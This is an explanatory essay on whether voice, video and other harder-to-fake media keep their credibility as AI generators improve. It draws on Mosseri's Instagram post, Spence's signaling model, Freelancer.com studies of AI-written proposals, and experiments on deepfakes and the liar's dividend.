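# How Long Harder-to-Generate Media Stay Trustworthy as Synthetic Content Improves

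## What does it mean to trust a medium because it is hard to fake?

Synthetic content is text, images, sound or video produced wholly or largely by an AI model, and a generator is any model that produces it. Once generators could easily produce convincing text, many people proposed relying on media (researchers often write "modalities"), or forms of communication, that were still hard to generate, such as a voice note instead of an email, shaky phone footage instead of a studio clip, a live call, or a meeting. A medium's advantage is the extra trust it earns because convincing fakes of it are harder or more expensive to make than fakes of another medium. For example, if people believe a video of a warehouse fire more readily than a written account because the video would take more work to fake, that extra trust is video's advantage over text. Many of the fakes are deepfakes, which are synthetic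 or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

### Mosseri's post

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made an unusually complete case for hard-to-fake media on 31 December 2025, complete because he also gave the main objection to it. The post was 20 slides of text, which Malik (2026), in *What Is Instagram's Adam Mosseri Really Saying in His Year End Memo*, reproduces in full. A longer version went up on Threads, Meta's text-based network. The argument on the slides runs in this order:

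1. Generators can now make photos and videos that nobody can distinguish from captured ones. The things that made individual creators matter, such as a distinctive voice, are open to anyone with the right tools.
2. Trust had already moved away from institutions and towards individuals who film themselves.
3. Good synthetic images still have a recognisable look, too slick and too smooth in the skin, but that will change.
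4. For now, a professional finish arouses suspicion. Friends send each other blurry photos and shaky clips in direct messages, the style has spread to public posts, and shrewd creators adopt it on purpose. Rawness has become proof, a way of saying "this is real because it's imperfect".
5. Generators will learn the imperfect style as well, and fairly soon. People will then have to look at who is speaking more than at what they say.
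6. Viewers will have to start from scepticism. This will take years and feel unpleasant, because people are disposed to believe their eyes.
7. Platforms will get worse at spotting synthetic content as it improves, so marking real media will be more practical than chasing fakes. Camera makers will sign each image cryptographically at capture.
8. Platforms should also show who is behind an account and favour original work in their rankings.

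Mosseri claims both that synthetic images are already indistinguishable from photographs and that they still look too smooth. Rawness can prove that an image is real only if the second claim holds for phone snapshots, which was already doubtful when he wrote it. He forecast that AI would one day generate unflattering pictures too, and an editor's note in The Decoder's *Instagram CEO argues humans must override their instinct to trust* says that it already does. Karten (2026) gives examples in *Instagram is betting on the momentum, not the reaction*. One of the most talked-about synthetic pictures of 2025, made with Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro, showed a woman in a café and impressed people because it looked like an ordinary iPhone photo. A company called Arcads sells synthetic "actors" who promote products in the manner of amateur reviewers. A TikTok account that an AI-literacy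 creator exposed as a synthetic scam had a video with 11 million views. "Rawness", Karten writes, "is now just part of the prompt." These cases came to notice because they fooled people, so they show that generators can produce the raw look but not how often viewers fall for it.

Other critics questioned the motive behind the post. Social Media Today's *Instagram Chief Outlines the Challenges of AI Content* treats it as an attempt to justify the flood of synthetic content by a company that spends heavily on tools for making it. Engadget's *Instagram chief* adds that Mosseri leaves verification to camera makers and offers few details about how signing would work at scale. Both complaints are fair, but neither addresses the prediction that generators will copy whatever style people currently read as honest.

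Instagram has since acted mainly on labelling. Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that on 2 December 2026 Instagram announced it would stop recommending photorealistic images, video and realistic audio whose creators had not disclosed the use of AI. The rule covers realistic content, so a grainy synthetic clip needs a label as much as a glossy one. It depends on creators disclosing their use of AI and on software that detects it when they don't, and Instagram concedes that the software misses some posts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, also expects more false positives. Mosseri had said that this kind of identification would get worse with time.

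### Difficulty and source

Mosseri's post gives two different grounds for believing a recording. When he calls rawness proof, he appeals to difficulty. The clip is probably real because a fake this good would be hard to make, so a viewer judges it by studying the recording. When he tells people to look at who is speaking, he appeals to source. Something ties the clip to a person or organisation that will face consequences if it turns out to be false. The viewer can then ignore how the clip looks and ask who vouches for it, how anyone would know that they really did, and what they stand to lose.

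People have long believed text mostly because of its source, since a false sentence is as easy to write as a true one. Readers believe a newspaper report because the paper has a name, an editor, a reputation and a legal address, and fewer of them would believe the same words on an unsigned sheet. The difficulty of writing well did help a little. A long, fluent, well-informed letter used to show that somebody had spent time on it, and clumsy English gave away many swindles. Text generators have made those signals unreliable, but a signed article in a paper with a reputation to protect is roughly as trustworthy as before.

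Readers often look for signs of a credible source instead of checking the source itself. Grinstein (2026), drawing on a career in documentary production, argues in *How AI Is Accelerating Our Flawed Relationship With Documentary Truth* that fake newspapers succeeded because their fonts, mastheads and columns looked right, so readers had half decided to trust them before reading a word. In his account, trust in non-fiction rested on institutions and shared conventions, and for years reality television and social media used the conventions without the institutions. Now that software can generate the conventions too, he writes, "What remains is accountability." Text is vulnerable because a masthead is as easy to copy as a sentence. Readers can guard against this by checking that an article came from the newspaper it names, which they cannot establish by studying the typeface.

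With voice and video, trusting the source is harder to separate from trusting that the medium is hard to fake, because people recognized the source by features that were hard to fake. A woman who picked up the phone and heard her brother was relying on him, but her only evidence that he was speaking was that his voice was hard to copy. Once a generator can copy it, the sound no longer identifies him, however trustworthy he is. She needs another way to confirm who is calling, such as ringing him back on the number she already has. Calling back is a simple form of authentication, which means checking who sent something, usually with a cryptographic key, instead of judging how it looks or sounds.

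The raw style that Mosseri praises probably gained its credibility in a similar way. It developed in direct messages between people who knew each other. A blurry picture of a friend's new shoes was believable because the friend had sent it, not because it was blurry. When a stranger posts the same kind of picture to millions of people, that reason to believe it is gone. Malik comes close to this point when he remarks that trust in the person who posts is nothing new, since Instagram began as a set of personal networks that carried reputation with them.

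Not every fact about an account makes its owner accountable. Mosseri wants platforms to show where an account is, when it was created and what else it has posted, according to the longer version of his post quoted in BetaNews' *Adam Mosseri suggests highlighting 'real media' rather than AI content*. A patient forger can supply all of that. Karten describes two makers of synthetic influencers whose accounts have 2.2 million followers between them. Such accounts can acquire a location, an age and a long history of posts, but they have no named person who would suffer for a lie. Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, reports Meta's move to label certain Facebook accounts "AI-generated Page", which gives viewers a more useful fact if Meta applies the label correctly.

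Karten's answer to Mosseri is that creators will stand out through craft, citing comic videos that take up to six weeks to make. That may be good advice for creators who want an audience, but as a reason to believe what a video shows, it still relies on difficulty, now based on labour instead of blur.

### The ladder of media

People who doubt a message tend to ask for confirmation in a medium that is harder to fake. A suspicious text leads to a request for a photo, then a voice call, a video call and perhaps a meeting. The table lists these media from easiest to hardest to fake, with one way a recipient could tie each to a source.

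| Medium | What a forger has to get right | A possible tie to a source |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Plausible wording | A byline in a publication the reader can contact |
| Still image | Light, anatomy and background that agree with each other | A credited photographer or agency |
| Recorded voice | One particular person's sound and way of talking | A call back to a number the listener already had |
| Recorded video | Face, movement and sound that agree from frame to frame | A news organisation that shot or checked the footage |
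| Live video | The same, at the speed of conversation, in reply to unscripted questions | A call that the recipient placed |
| Meeting in person | A human being in the room | A shared acquaintance, or an identity document |

The ranking of media by how hard they are to fake is rough. A short voice clip may be easier to fake than a detailed photograph, and the difficulty depends heavily on whether the fake has to resemble someone the audience knows. The ranking has not always existed, either. The Decoder cites a 2017 remark by Ian Goodfellow, co-inventor of an influential early type of generator, that it was "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could use video for decades to verify events. On that view, the media that were hardest to fake were never inherently secure, and for a while it was just much easier to record an event than to fabricate one.

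A medium that is harder to fake does not necessarily have a stronger tie to its source. Text is among the easiest media to fake and live video among the hardest, but a byline in a newspaper with lawyers and a reputation can be a better reason for belief than a video call with a stranger. Switching to a harder-to-fake medium improves the tie to a source only if the person switching also picks a channel that a forger does not control.

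### Measuring how well people can tell

Researchers usually measure how hard a medium is to fake by testing whether people can tell real examples from synthetic ones. Suppose a viewer watches ten clips, five real and five synthetic, and labels each one. Random guessing would get five right on average, so the chance level is 50%. A viewer who gets seven right has an accuracy of 70%, which is a margin of 20 percentage points over chance. The margin is more useful than the accuracy alone because it shows that a viewer who scores 55%, only 5 points above chance, can barely tell the difference.

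Ten clips are too few to prove much about whether a viewer can spot fakes. Someone guessing by coin toss will get seven or more right about one time in six. With a hundred clips, the chance of getting 70 or more right by luck falls to about one in 25,000. The mix of clips also affects the score, since a viewer who always answers "real" will score 90% if nine out of ten clips are real.

A shrinking margin is one sign that a medium is losing its advantage, but a medium with no margin can still have some advantage. If a perfect fake video cost a million dollars, viewers couldn't spot one, but they would still be right to believe most videos because few forgers would pay. Generators therefore erode a medium's advantage both by making fakes better and by making them cheaper. Mosseri has both effects in mind, and DIYPhotography's *Instagram Head Says Cameras Are Chasing the Wrong Aesthetic* quotes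 him on the second, that AI is making "polish cheap".

Lasting trust is trust that survives better and cheaper generators. One test is to imagine a generator that can make a flawless fake of anything for free, and ask what reason for belief would remain. A stranger's shaky video would give viewers no reason to believe it, but the same video from a news agency that employs the camera operator would keep most of its credibility, as long as viewers could confirm that the agency published it. The test is useful even if no such generator exists, because it separates the part of people's trust that depends on the state of the technology from the part that does not.

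A reason for trust that passes the test still helps only the viewers who see it. One reader of Malik's essay described a New Zealand news site that illustrated an article on homeless old people with a photo of a couple in sleeping bags at a bus terminus. Some commenters declared the photo fake and concluded that the problem did not exist. The article included statistics and quotations from officials, but Malik's reader thought the commenters had never opened it.

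### The case for switching

Trust that fails the test can still be useful for a time, and moving to a harder medium has practical advantages over the alternatives, including that people can do it today. A man who gets an odd message from his daughter asking for money can call her within a minute, without new equipment or any agreement between companies. Signing at capture works only where the camera, the editing software and the platform all support it. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced for Google that the Pixel 10 would be the first Pixel phone to attach a signed record of origin to every photo from its camera app, but these signatures do not cover photos people have already taken or photos from cameras that do not sign.

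Switching to a medium that is harder to fake also raises forgers' costs immediately. A fraudster who sends generated text to 50,000 addresses pays almost nothing for each one. If the recipients will act only after a phone call, he needs a voice for each target and a way to keep up a conversation, so many of the 50,000 are no longer worth the trouble. This protects his lower-priority targets even if he can fake a call.

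Switching to a medium that is harder to fake also burdens honest people, though usually less than forgers. Phone footage takes almost no effort to make, but photographers whose real work looks polished come under suspicion, and a source who has to stay anonymous may be unable to offer a voice or a face. The value of the switch depends on whether it stays much harder for forgers than for honest senders. The difference is large for the man ringing his daughter. He only has to make a one-minute call, but if he dials the number he has always had for her, a forger needs control of her phone line as well as a copy of her voice.

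## When does a costly medium separate honest senders from forgers?

A phone call protects a man who rings his daughter because it takes him a minute and would take a forger far more effort. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Spence (1973) worked out when such a difference carries information. He asked what an employer can learn from job applicants who all have reason to present themselves as good workers, and concluded that the employer can rely on an act that is worthwhile for good workers but not for bad ones. Such an act is called a costly signal, and people believe it because a dishonest sender would be worse off for sending it.

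### Spence's model

In Spence's main example, an employer cannot tell two groups of workers apart before hiring them. A less productive worker is worth 1 to the employer and a more productive worker is worth 2. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5, counting time and strain as well as money. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and a wage of 1 to everyone else. Buying more than y*, or some but less than y*, adds cost without raising the wage, so each worker chooses between y* and nothing.

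- A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so she goes without if y* is more than 1.
- A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, so he buys it if y* is less than 2.

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups of workers completely. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker who bought the education would end up with 0.5 instead of 1, while a more productive worker ends up with 1.25 instead of 1. The education in this example teaches nobody anything useful, and it distinguishes the groups only because it costs more productive workers less.

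If education cost both groups the same, any requirement that attracted one group would attract the other, however expensive it was. Workers might still buy it. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and the employer pays 1 to workers without the education and 1.5, the average worth of the two groups, to workers with it. As long as the education costs less than 0.5, every worker buys it, and the employer can't use it to tell the groups apart.

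Spence reserved "signal" for features that people can change, such as education, and used "index" for fixed ones, such as age. He also noticed that a changeable feature can work as an index when changing it costs more than it could bring in. His example was owning a house to look creditworthy to a lender. Before voice generators, a person's voice on the telephone was this kind of index, because hiring a mimic was rarely worth the money for a criminal.

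Spence's model covers senders who appear too rarely to build a reputation. Spence remarks that the cost of the signal takes the place of the reputation for reliability that more prominent people can earn. A stranger with a video is in the same position as the job applicants in his model.

### What a forger stands to gain

In Spence's model, both groups gain the same amount, 1, from being taken for good workers. Forgers differ greatly in what they gain, so whom a costly medium protects depends on how much the forger stands to make. A medium keeps a forger out when a convincing fake costs more than he expects to make from it. It stays usable for honest people when a real recording costs them less than they gain from being believed.

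In an invented example, a convincing fake video costs $500, and a scammer wants to send a personalized one to each of 10,000 people. If one in a thousand sends him $5,000, he would spend $5 million to collect $50,000, so he doesn't try. If the price drops to $0.50, he spends $5,000 and makes a profit of $45,000. Another fraudster has a single target, a finance director, and a 10% chance of getting a $1 million transfer. He expects $100,000 from one video, so even the $500 price would not deter him.

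| | Expected take per fake | Profit per fake at $500 | Profit per fake at $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk scam | $5 | −$495 | $4.50 |
| Targeted fraud | $100,000 | $99,500 | $99,999.50 |

The thousandfold fall in price makes the bulk scam profitable but raises the profit on the targeted fraud by only half a percent. A costly medium therefore protects people against bulk forgery as long as a fake costs more than the average target yields. Cost alone would deter the finance director's attacker only if a fake cost more than $100,000, so she is safe only while no generator can produce a video good enough to fool her.

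A costly medium protects against bulk forgery only if the forger has to make a new fake for each target. A fake clip of a celebrity recommending an investment has to be made only once. If it costs $500 to make and a million people see it, the cost is a twentieth of a cent per viewer. Broadcast fakes can therefore be profitable even when video is too expensive for forgers to send separate fake messages to thousands of families.

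A charge that is the same for everyone can also separate honest senders from forgers, but only if honest senders gain more from each message than forgers do. Proposals for computational postage on email were based on that hope. Harder-to-generate media rely instead on real recordings taking less time and money to make than fakes. When a fake costs $0.50, even that can reverse, because the five minutes an honest person spends filming and sending a clip may be worth more than $0.50.

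### When honest people use generators too

A medium can also stop being informative without any forgery. For example, a manager who used to record a short video for each employee's birthday might now record one and have a generator turn it into 200, each with the right name and a remark about the person's work. The videos no longer show that she spent a minute thinking about the employee or was in front of a camera that day. Someone impersonating her also becomes harder to catch, because her genuine messages now have the same synthetic traces as a forgery.

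In Spence's terms, honest senders have stopped making the effort, so its absence no longer distinguishes anyone. Job applications are the best-measured case. Most applicants who use a text generator are real people with real skills, but employers valued the cover letter partly because it showed that the applicant had put in effort.

### What happened to job applications

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data covered 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Employers had little other information about the applicants. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers were getting around 60 applications within minutes, and "it's really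 hard to figure out who is good and who is bad".

The researchers had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the details of the job and avoided boilerplate. Questions about fit to the particular job counted double, and near-copies of a freelancer's other proposals got no credit for fit. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised the chance of being hired for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 as much as a $26 price cut. By the spring of 2024, the same advantage was equivalent to a price cut of about $15.

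Applicants had spent only a minute and a half on average reading the job post and writing a proposal, but that time was an informative signal because careless applicants didn't bother to spend it. The same freelancer wrote a better-fitting proposal when she spent longer on it, and freelancers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. The longer an applicant spent on one of these proposals, the lower it scored, perhaps because editing made the text match the job post less closely. A higher score no longer predicted that a hired freelancer would do the job well. Time spent on the proposal still did, but employers could not see it.

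To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert built a version of Spence's model from the earlier data and simulated the same market with proposals that carried no information. The most able fifth of freelancers won work 19% less often, and the least able fifth won work 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired worse workers at lower prices. The simulation represents the end point of the process, which the real market had not reached by 2024. The remaining $15 premium for tailored proposals is more than half of the original, although their abstract describes the premium as gone.

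In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025, revised November 2026) studied the same site. Only freelancers on certain paid plans could use the writing tool, so they compared people with and without access before and after its launch. They used data on 5.8 million applications over eight months of 2023 and measured fit by how closely the distinctive words in a letter matched those in the job post. Freelancers who had previously written the most generic letters benefited most from the tool. After its launch, the link between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared.

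Employers could not see who had used the tool, and the link between good letters and replies weakened by 36% even for letters written without it, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Freelancers who wrote their own letters apparently lost some of the credit for them. Some of these freelancers may have used ChatGPT or GPT-4, which the researchers could not observe, so the 36% probably overstates the penalty on people who wrote their letters themselves. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted good letters by 51%, compared with 29% for new employers.

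Both studies followed a real market, where many other things changed at once. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, ran controlled experiments instead. They recruited 343 people to write pitches, either for a job in data science or consulting or for a start-up in retail or education. Each person wrote in a field they knew and in one they did not, first alone and then with ChatGPT allowed. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, judged how likely each writer was to be an expert.

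Evaluators rated pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher, and the ratings varied less. Screening errors rose by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure. Evaluators were willing to pay 6 to 9% more, a little over $2 per pitch, for a more expensive check such as a background investigation.

The loss of accuracy is small, and a short pitch from a stranger was weak evidence of expertise even when a person had to write it. Half the writers were experts, so someone who answered "50%" every time would have had an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators did worse, averaging 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, and the difference between those two could easily be chance. The rise in errors is clear only on measures that count proportional changes or the evaluators' own uncertainty.

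Two other projects support this. *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues), accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvement came in standard passages that recruiters paid little attention to. Recruiters who learned that applicants had used language models placed more value on good letters written without them. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* (Cong, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines loan requests on an online credit platform. ChatGPT made the requests better written but less informative about the borrower, and lenders who adjusted to this relied more on hard data.

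### How much of a signal can survive

Fifteen dollars is still a cost, and a signal may keep some value as long as it costs honest people less than dishonest ones, even if the gap has narrowed. Cui and colleagues found a small sign of this among letters drafted by the AI tool. Most freelancers sent the draft almost untouched. When a freelancer spent longer revising a draft than they usually did, the chance of an offer was about 0.3 percentage points higher, two-thirds of the average offer rate for such letters. Freelancers may also have taken more care over jobs that suited them, so the editing may not explain the whole difference.

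But the signal loses value quickly as the two groups' costs converge. In Spence's example, honest workers pay 0.5 per unit of the signal and the others pay 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates them. If honest workers paid 0.9, only requirements between 1 and about 1.1 would work. The signal would still separate the groups, but it would hardly be worth sending, because honest workers would have to spend at least nine-tenths of what they gained from being believed.

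A difference in cost also separates senders only if the signal is available in a suitable amount. Spence gives a case in which education comes only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit is too little to keep the less productive out, and three cost the more productive more than they would gain, so no signal works even though the costs differ. The same can happen with media. If a written proposal proves nothing and a meeting takes a flight, a freelancer in Pakistan bidding for a $100 job has no affordable way to stand out. Recorded and live video matter to such freelancers because they fall between the two in cost. When Cowgill and colleagues asked people in the hiring role what they would use instead of written pitches, the most common answer was an interview.

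Generators do not always narrow the gap, either. Cowgill and colleagues model the quality of a pitch as the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise, so the gap narrows if non-experts get the larger boost and widens if experts do. Non-experts gained more among writers from English-speaking countries, as expected. Experts gained more among writers from other countries, perhaps because they knew enough of the field's English vocabulary to direct ChatGPT well. Evaluators' errors about this second group fell by roughly a sixth on one measure and barely changed on another. The finding applies to writing because a generator can help an able person express what she knows. It applies poorly to forged videos of real people, because a person's genuine video was already convincing and only the forger needs the help.

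Receivers can also combine several weak signals. Spence pointed out that education is a bundle of years, grades, institutions and recommendations. Suppose 20% of messages are genuine, and a check passes 90% of genuine messages and 45% of forged ones. A message that passes has about a 33% chance of being genuine. If it passes three such independent checks, the chance rises to about 67%, and if it passes six, to about 94%.

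This calculation assumes that a forger who passes one check is no more likely than other forgers to pass the next. That may not hold for checks on the face, voice and background noise of a single video, because one good generator can supply all three. In that case, a forger who passes the first check will probably pass the others, so they add very little. Checks are stronger in combination when each requires something different from the forger. To get past a video check, a call to a number the recipient already had, and a question about a private event, a forger needs a generator, control of a phone line and inside knowledge.

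Employers on Freelancer.com responded in roughly this way. After the writing tool arrived, the link between getting a reply and a freelancer's reputation score, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change over the following months in how many jobs employers filled, what they paid or how many jobs were completed. Newcomers may have borne part of the burden. In the later part of the data that Galdin and Silbert used, 84% of applicants had never won a job on the site, so they had no record to show. For those who had one, it was a poor substitute for a good proposal, as Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about applicants besides the proposal, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in their ability.

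## Do audiences trust video more than text, and does that trust survive fakes?

Employers in Spence's model pay educated workers more because past hiring has taught them what education indicates. Viewers learned to rely on video in a similar way, since for most of their lives footage of a politician speaking meant that the politician had spoken. Researchers can test how much more people believe video than text, and whether they keep believing video once they know software can fabricate it.

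### The size of video's advantage

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 existing clips on 7,609 Americans, using 48 political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, a participant was equally likely to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing. After showing a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, for example, the researchers asked participants whether Sanders had really said this and, separately, whether they agreed with him.

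People who watched a clip believed more firmly that the event had happened than people who read the transcript. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 videos, so the average viewer believed more firmly than about 60% of readers. Video had much less effect on opinions. Viewers agreed with the message only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations more than readers did, respectively, and were 0.08 standard deviations more willing to share it in both experiments. The largest effect any clip had on opinions was smaller than the smallest effect any clip had on belief.

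Video is more convincing than text mainly as evidence that something happened. This matters most when people disagree about a fact, such as whether a warehouse burned down. It also matters to a fraudster who has cloned a daughter's voice and only has to convince her father that she is calling, not change his opinions.

Video's advantage over text is less clear when the events are fabricated. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from the autumn of 2020 with 5,724 people. In the first, participants read an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also carried an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, audio, text or a sketch by an impersonator. The video deceived about 42% of its viewers, no more than the other formats. One possible reason is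 that a written scandal looks more natural in a news feed than a bare transcript does in a survey. Deepfakes in 2020 also often had visible flaws. Participants were quicker to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence for it.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also make people doubt real recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in 2019 that once people know convincing deepfakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. They called the benefit to that person the liar's dividend.

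*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability, from the audience's perspective, that a genuine recording is fake. Suppose 5% of damaging recordings are fabricated. A detector, software that judges from the content alone whether a file is real or synthetic, catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings. Out of 1,000 recordings, 855 genuine ones and 10 fakes pass, so there is about a 1% chance that a politician who denies one of these is telling the truth. If half of all damaging recordings are fabricated, the chance rises to 18%. If the detector also catches only 20% of fakes, it rises to 47%.

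A politician can benefit from dismissing real evidence as fake even while fakes are rare, as long as people think fakes are common. Most people know that anyone can type a false quotation, so denial should work better against a written report than against a video.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested how people respond when politicians call real stories fake. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then saw a reply, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

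The table shows how much support for the politician changed, in standard deviations, compared with when the politician stayed silent. It covers the two experiments that used both text and video, with 2,503 people in 2021 and 4,432 in 2022.

| Reply | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
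| Blames opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 text groups, about 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34% when the politician claimed the story was fake. In a later text-only experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked 2,838 people whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Of those who saw no reply from the politician, 44% thought so, compared with 35 or 36% of those who saw one. Earlier experiments with a vaguer question found no clear change in belief, so some of the extra support may have come from people who liked seeing a politician respond forcefully.

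Part of the liar's dividend may be older than deepfakes. In an experiment with 2,996 people, politicians who claimed that a story was misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. They did not do clearly better than those who simply denied the story, which politicians have always been able to do.

False denials of videos mostly failed in these experiments, but that may not have lasted. The one that succeeded came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high and only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. Schiff and colleagues could not rule out that differences between the two samples explained the result instead. Both video experiments also predate generators that made realistic video cheap to produce, so a viewer in 2026 has much better reason to take such a denial seriously.

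Dismissing a recording as fake does not always work. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a recording of his voice was an AI fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares reactions to his tweet with reactions to a tweet that carried an actual deepfake, and finds that Ardol's drew less trust and more uncertainty. One commenter told him that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake his voice.

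A denial can also be useful without convincing anybody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses commanders and governments who face video evidence at the International Criminal Court. They may delay the case or force the other side into an expensive dispute between experts by claiming the video is fake, even if the judges eventually accept it. Surveys of public support do not measure these delays and expenses.

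### Believing fakes and doubting real footage

Viewers can err by believing a fake or by doubting a real recording, and reducing one error can increase the other. If ten of 100 clips are fake, a viewer who believes everything accepts all ten fakes. A warier viewer who rejects half of the fakes and 30% of the real clips avoids five of those errors but wrongly rejects 27 real clips. Suspicion alone can't reduce both errors, so viewers need a better way to tell real clips from fakes.

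In an early British experiment, 2,005 adults watched one of three versions of a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Two versions left out the ending, which reveals that the video is fake. Only about 16% of the people who saw a shortened version believed that Obama had said it, about the same share as among those who saw the ending. But about 36% said they didn't know whether he had, compared with 28% of those who saw the ending. Uncertain participants trusted news on social media slightly less, but the drop linked to uncertainty averaged only 0.015 points on a four-point scale. The deepfake therefore made some viewers unsure about the video but had little effect on their trust in general.

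In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that merely knowing a video might be synthetic can also turn passive viewing into a search for anomalies. They tracked the eyes of 40 people watching real and synthetic clips, and found that where people looked depended more on whether they thought a clip was synthetic than on whether it was. Real footage has oddities too, such as strange shadows and compression errors, and a viewer looking for anomalies may take them as evidence of fakery.

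People who switch to a harder medium can therefore end up both believing fakes and doubting real recordings. At first they trust video more than text, and the first good forgers exploit that trust. As people learn about the forgeries, honest people's real recordings are believed less, while fakes still deceive viewers who haven't heard about the forgeries or who like what they see. Freelancers who wrote their own cover letters apparently lost credit in the same way after others began using the writing tool. Partisanship makes both problems worse, because the same person can accept a fake about the other party and reject a real recording of their own party.

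### Overconfidence and sharing

Viewers who accept a fake may also share it. To study who would do so, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026, *Sure Enough to Share?*) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were synthetic, made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants said whether AI or a person had made each clip, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. They classified 62.5% of the clips correctly and mistook real clips for synthetic ones almost as often as they mistook synthetic clips for real ones.

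Xue and colleagues distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: expecting a higher score than one gets, ranking oneself too high against other people, and being too certain of individual judgements. On average, participants clearly showed only the second, ranking themselves 12.8 percentile points too high. But the lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right while feeling 62% certain, and the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right while feeling 67% certain. Luck probably explains much of that contrast. With only 18 clips, chance alone would give equally able people scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 14.

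When the researchers analysed all three kinds together, only excessive certainty was associated with a greater willingness to share. People one standard deviation higher on it rated their willingness to share 0.33 points higher on a seven-point scale, where the average was 2.44. The link was positive for clips that participants thought were human-made and negative for clips they thought were synthetic. If this holds outside the survey, people who are wrongly sure that a fake is real are the most likely to forward it as real, and their relatives then receive it from someone they trust. However, the result is a correlation, and asking participants where each clip came from may have affected their answers about sharing.

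### Is trust in recordings collapsing?

Some philosophers expect the harm from deepfakes to extend beyond individual clips. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Don Fallis argues that deepfakes seriously threaten the knowledge people get from video. Regina Rini has argued that recordings act as a backstop for what people say, because listeners can check statements against them and speakers know this. If viewers have to trust whoever made a recording, it becomes another person's claim and no longer provides an independent check.

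In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) argues that trust in recordings has always depended on people. Viewers believe a news photograph because photographers and editors follow rules about altering pictures and punish those who break them. On this view, deepfakes add to the rule-breaking and make recordings less reliable by degrees, without changing the kind of knowledge that recordings give.

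He supports this with the history of photography. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold double-exposed portraits with "spirits" in them, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" American newspapers kept routinely altering pictures for decades. They largely stopped once press photographers made accuracy part of their professional identity and "faker" became an insult, even though photographs were no harder to fake than before.

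The history shows that a profession can restore trust in a medium that is easy to fake. But professional rules don't restrain people who post anonymously, because their jobs and reputations aren't at risk. Habgood-Coote's argument also relied on the deepfakes of his time being clumsy, such as a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck, and on better ones taking skill to make. Generators have since improved, so that part of his argument no longer holds.

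*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that AI generators did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that commentators had predicted. Simon and Altay attribute this partly to how little campaign material of any kind changes votes, and partly to how people choose whom to trust. For example, repeating a claim no longer makes it more believable if the audience distrusts its source. Election results are a crude measure of trust in recordings, though, since a voter may stop believing video altogether and still vote the same way.

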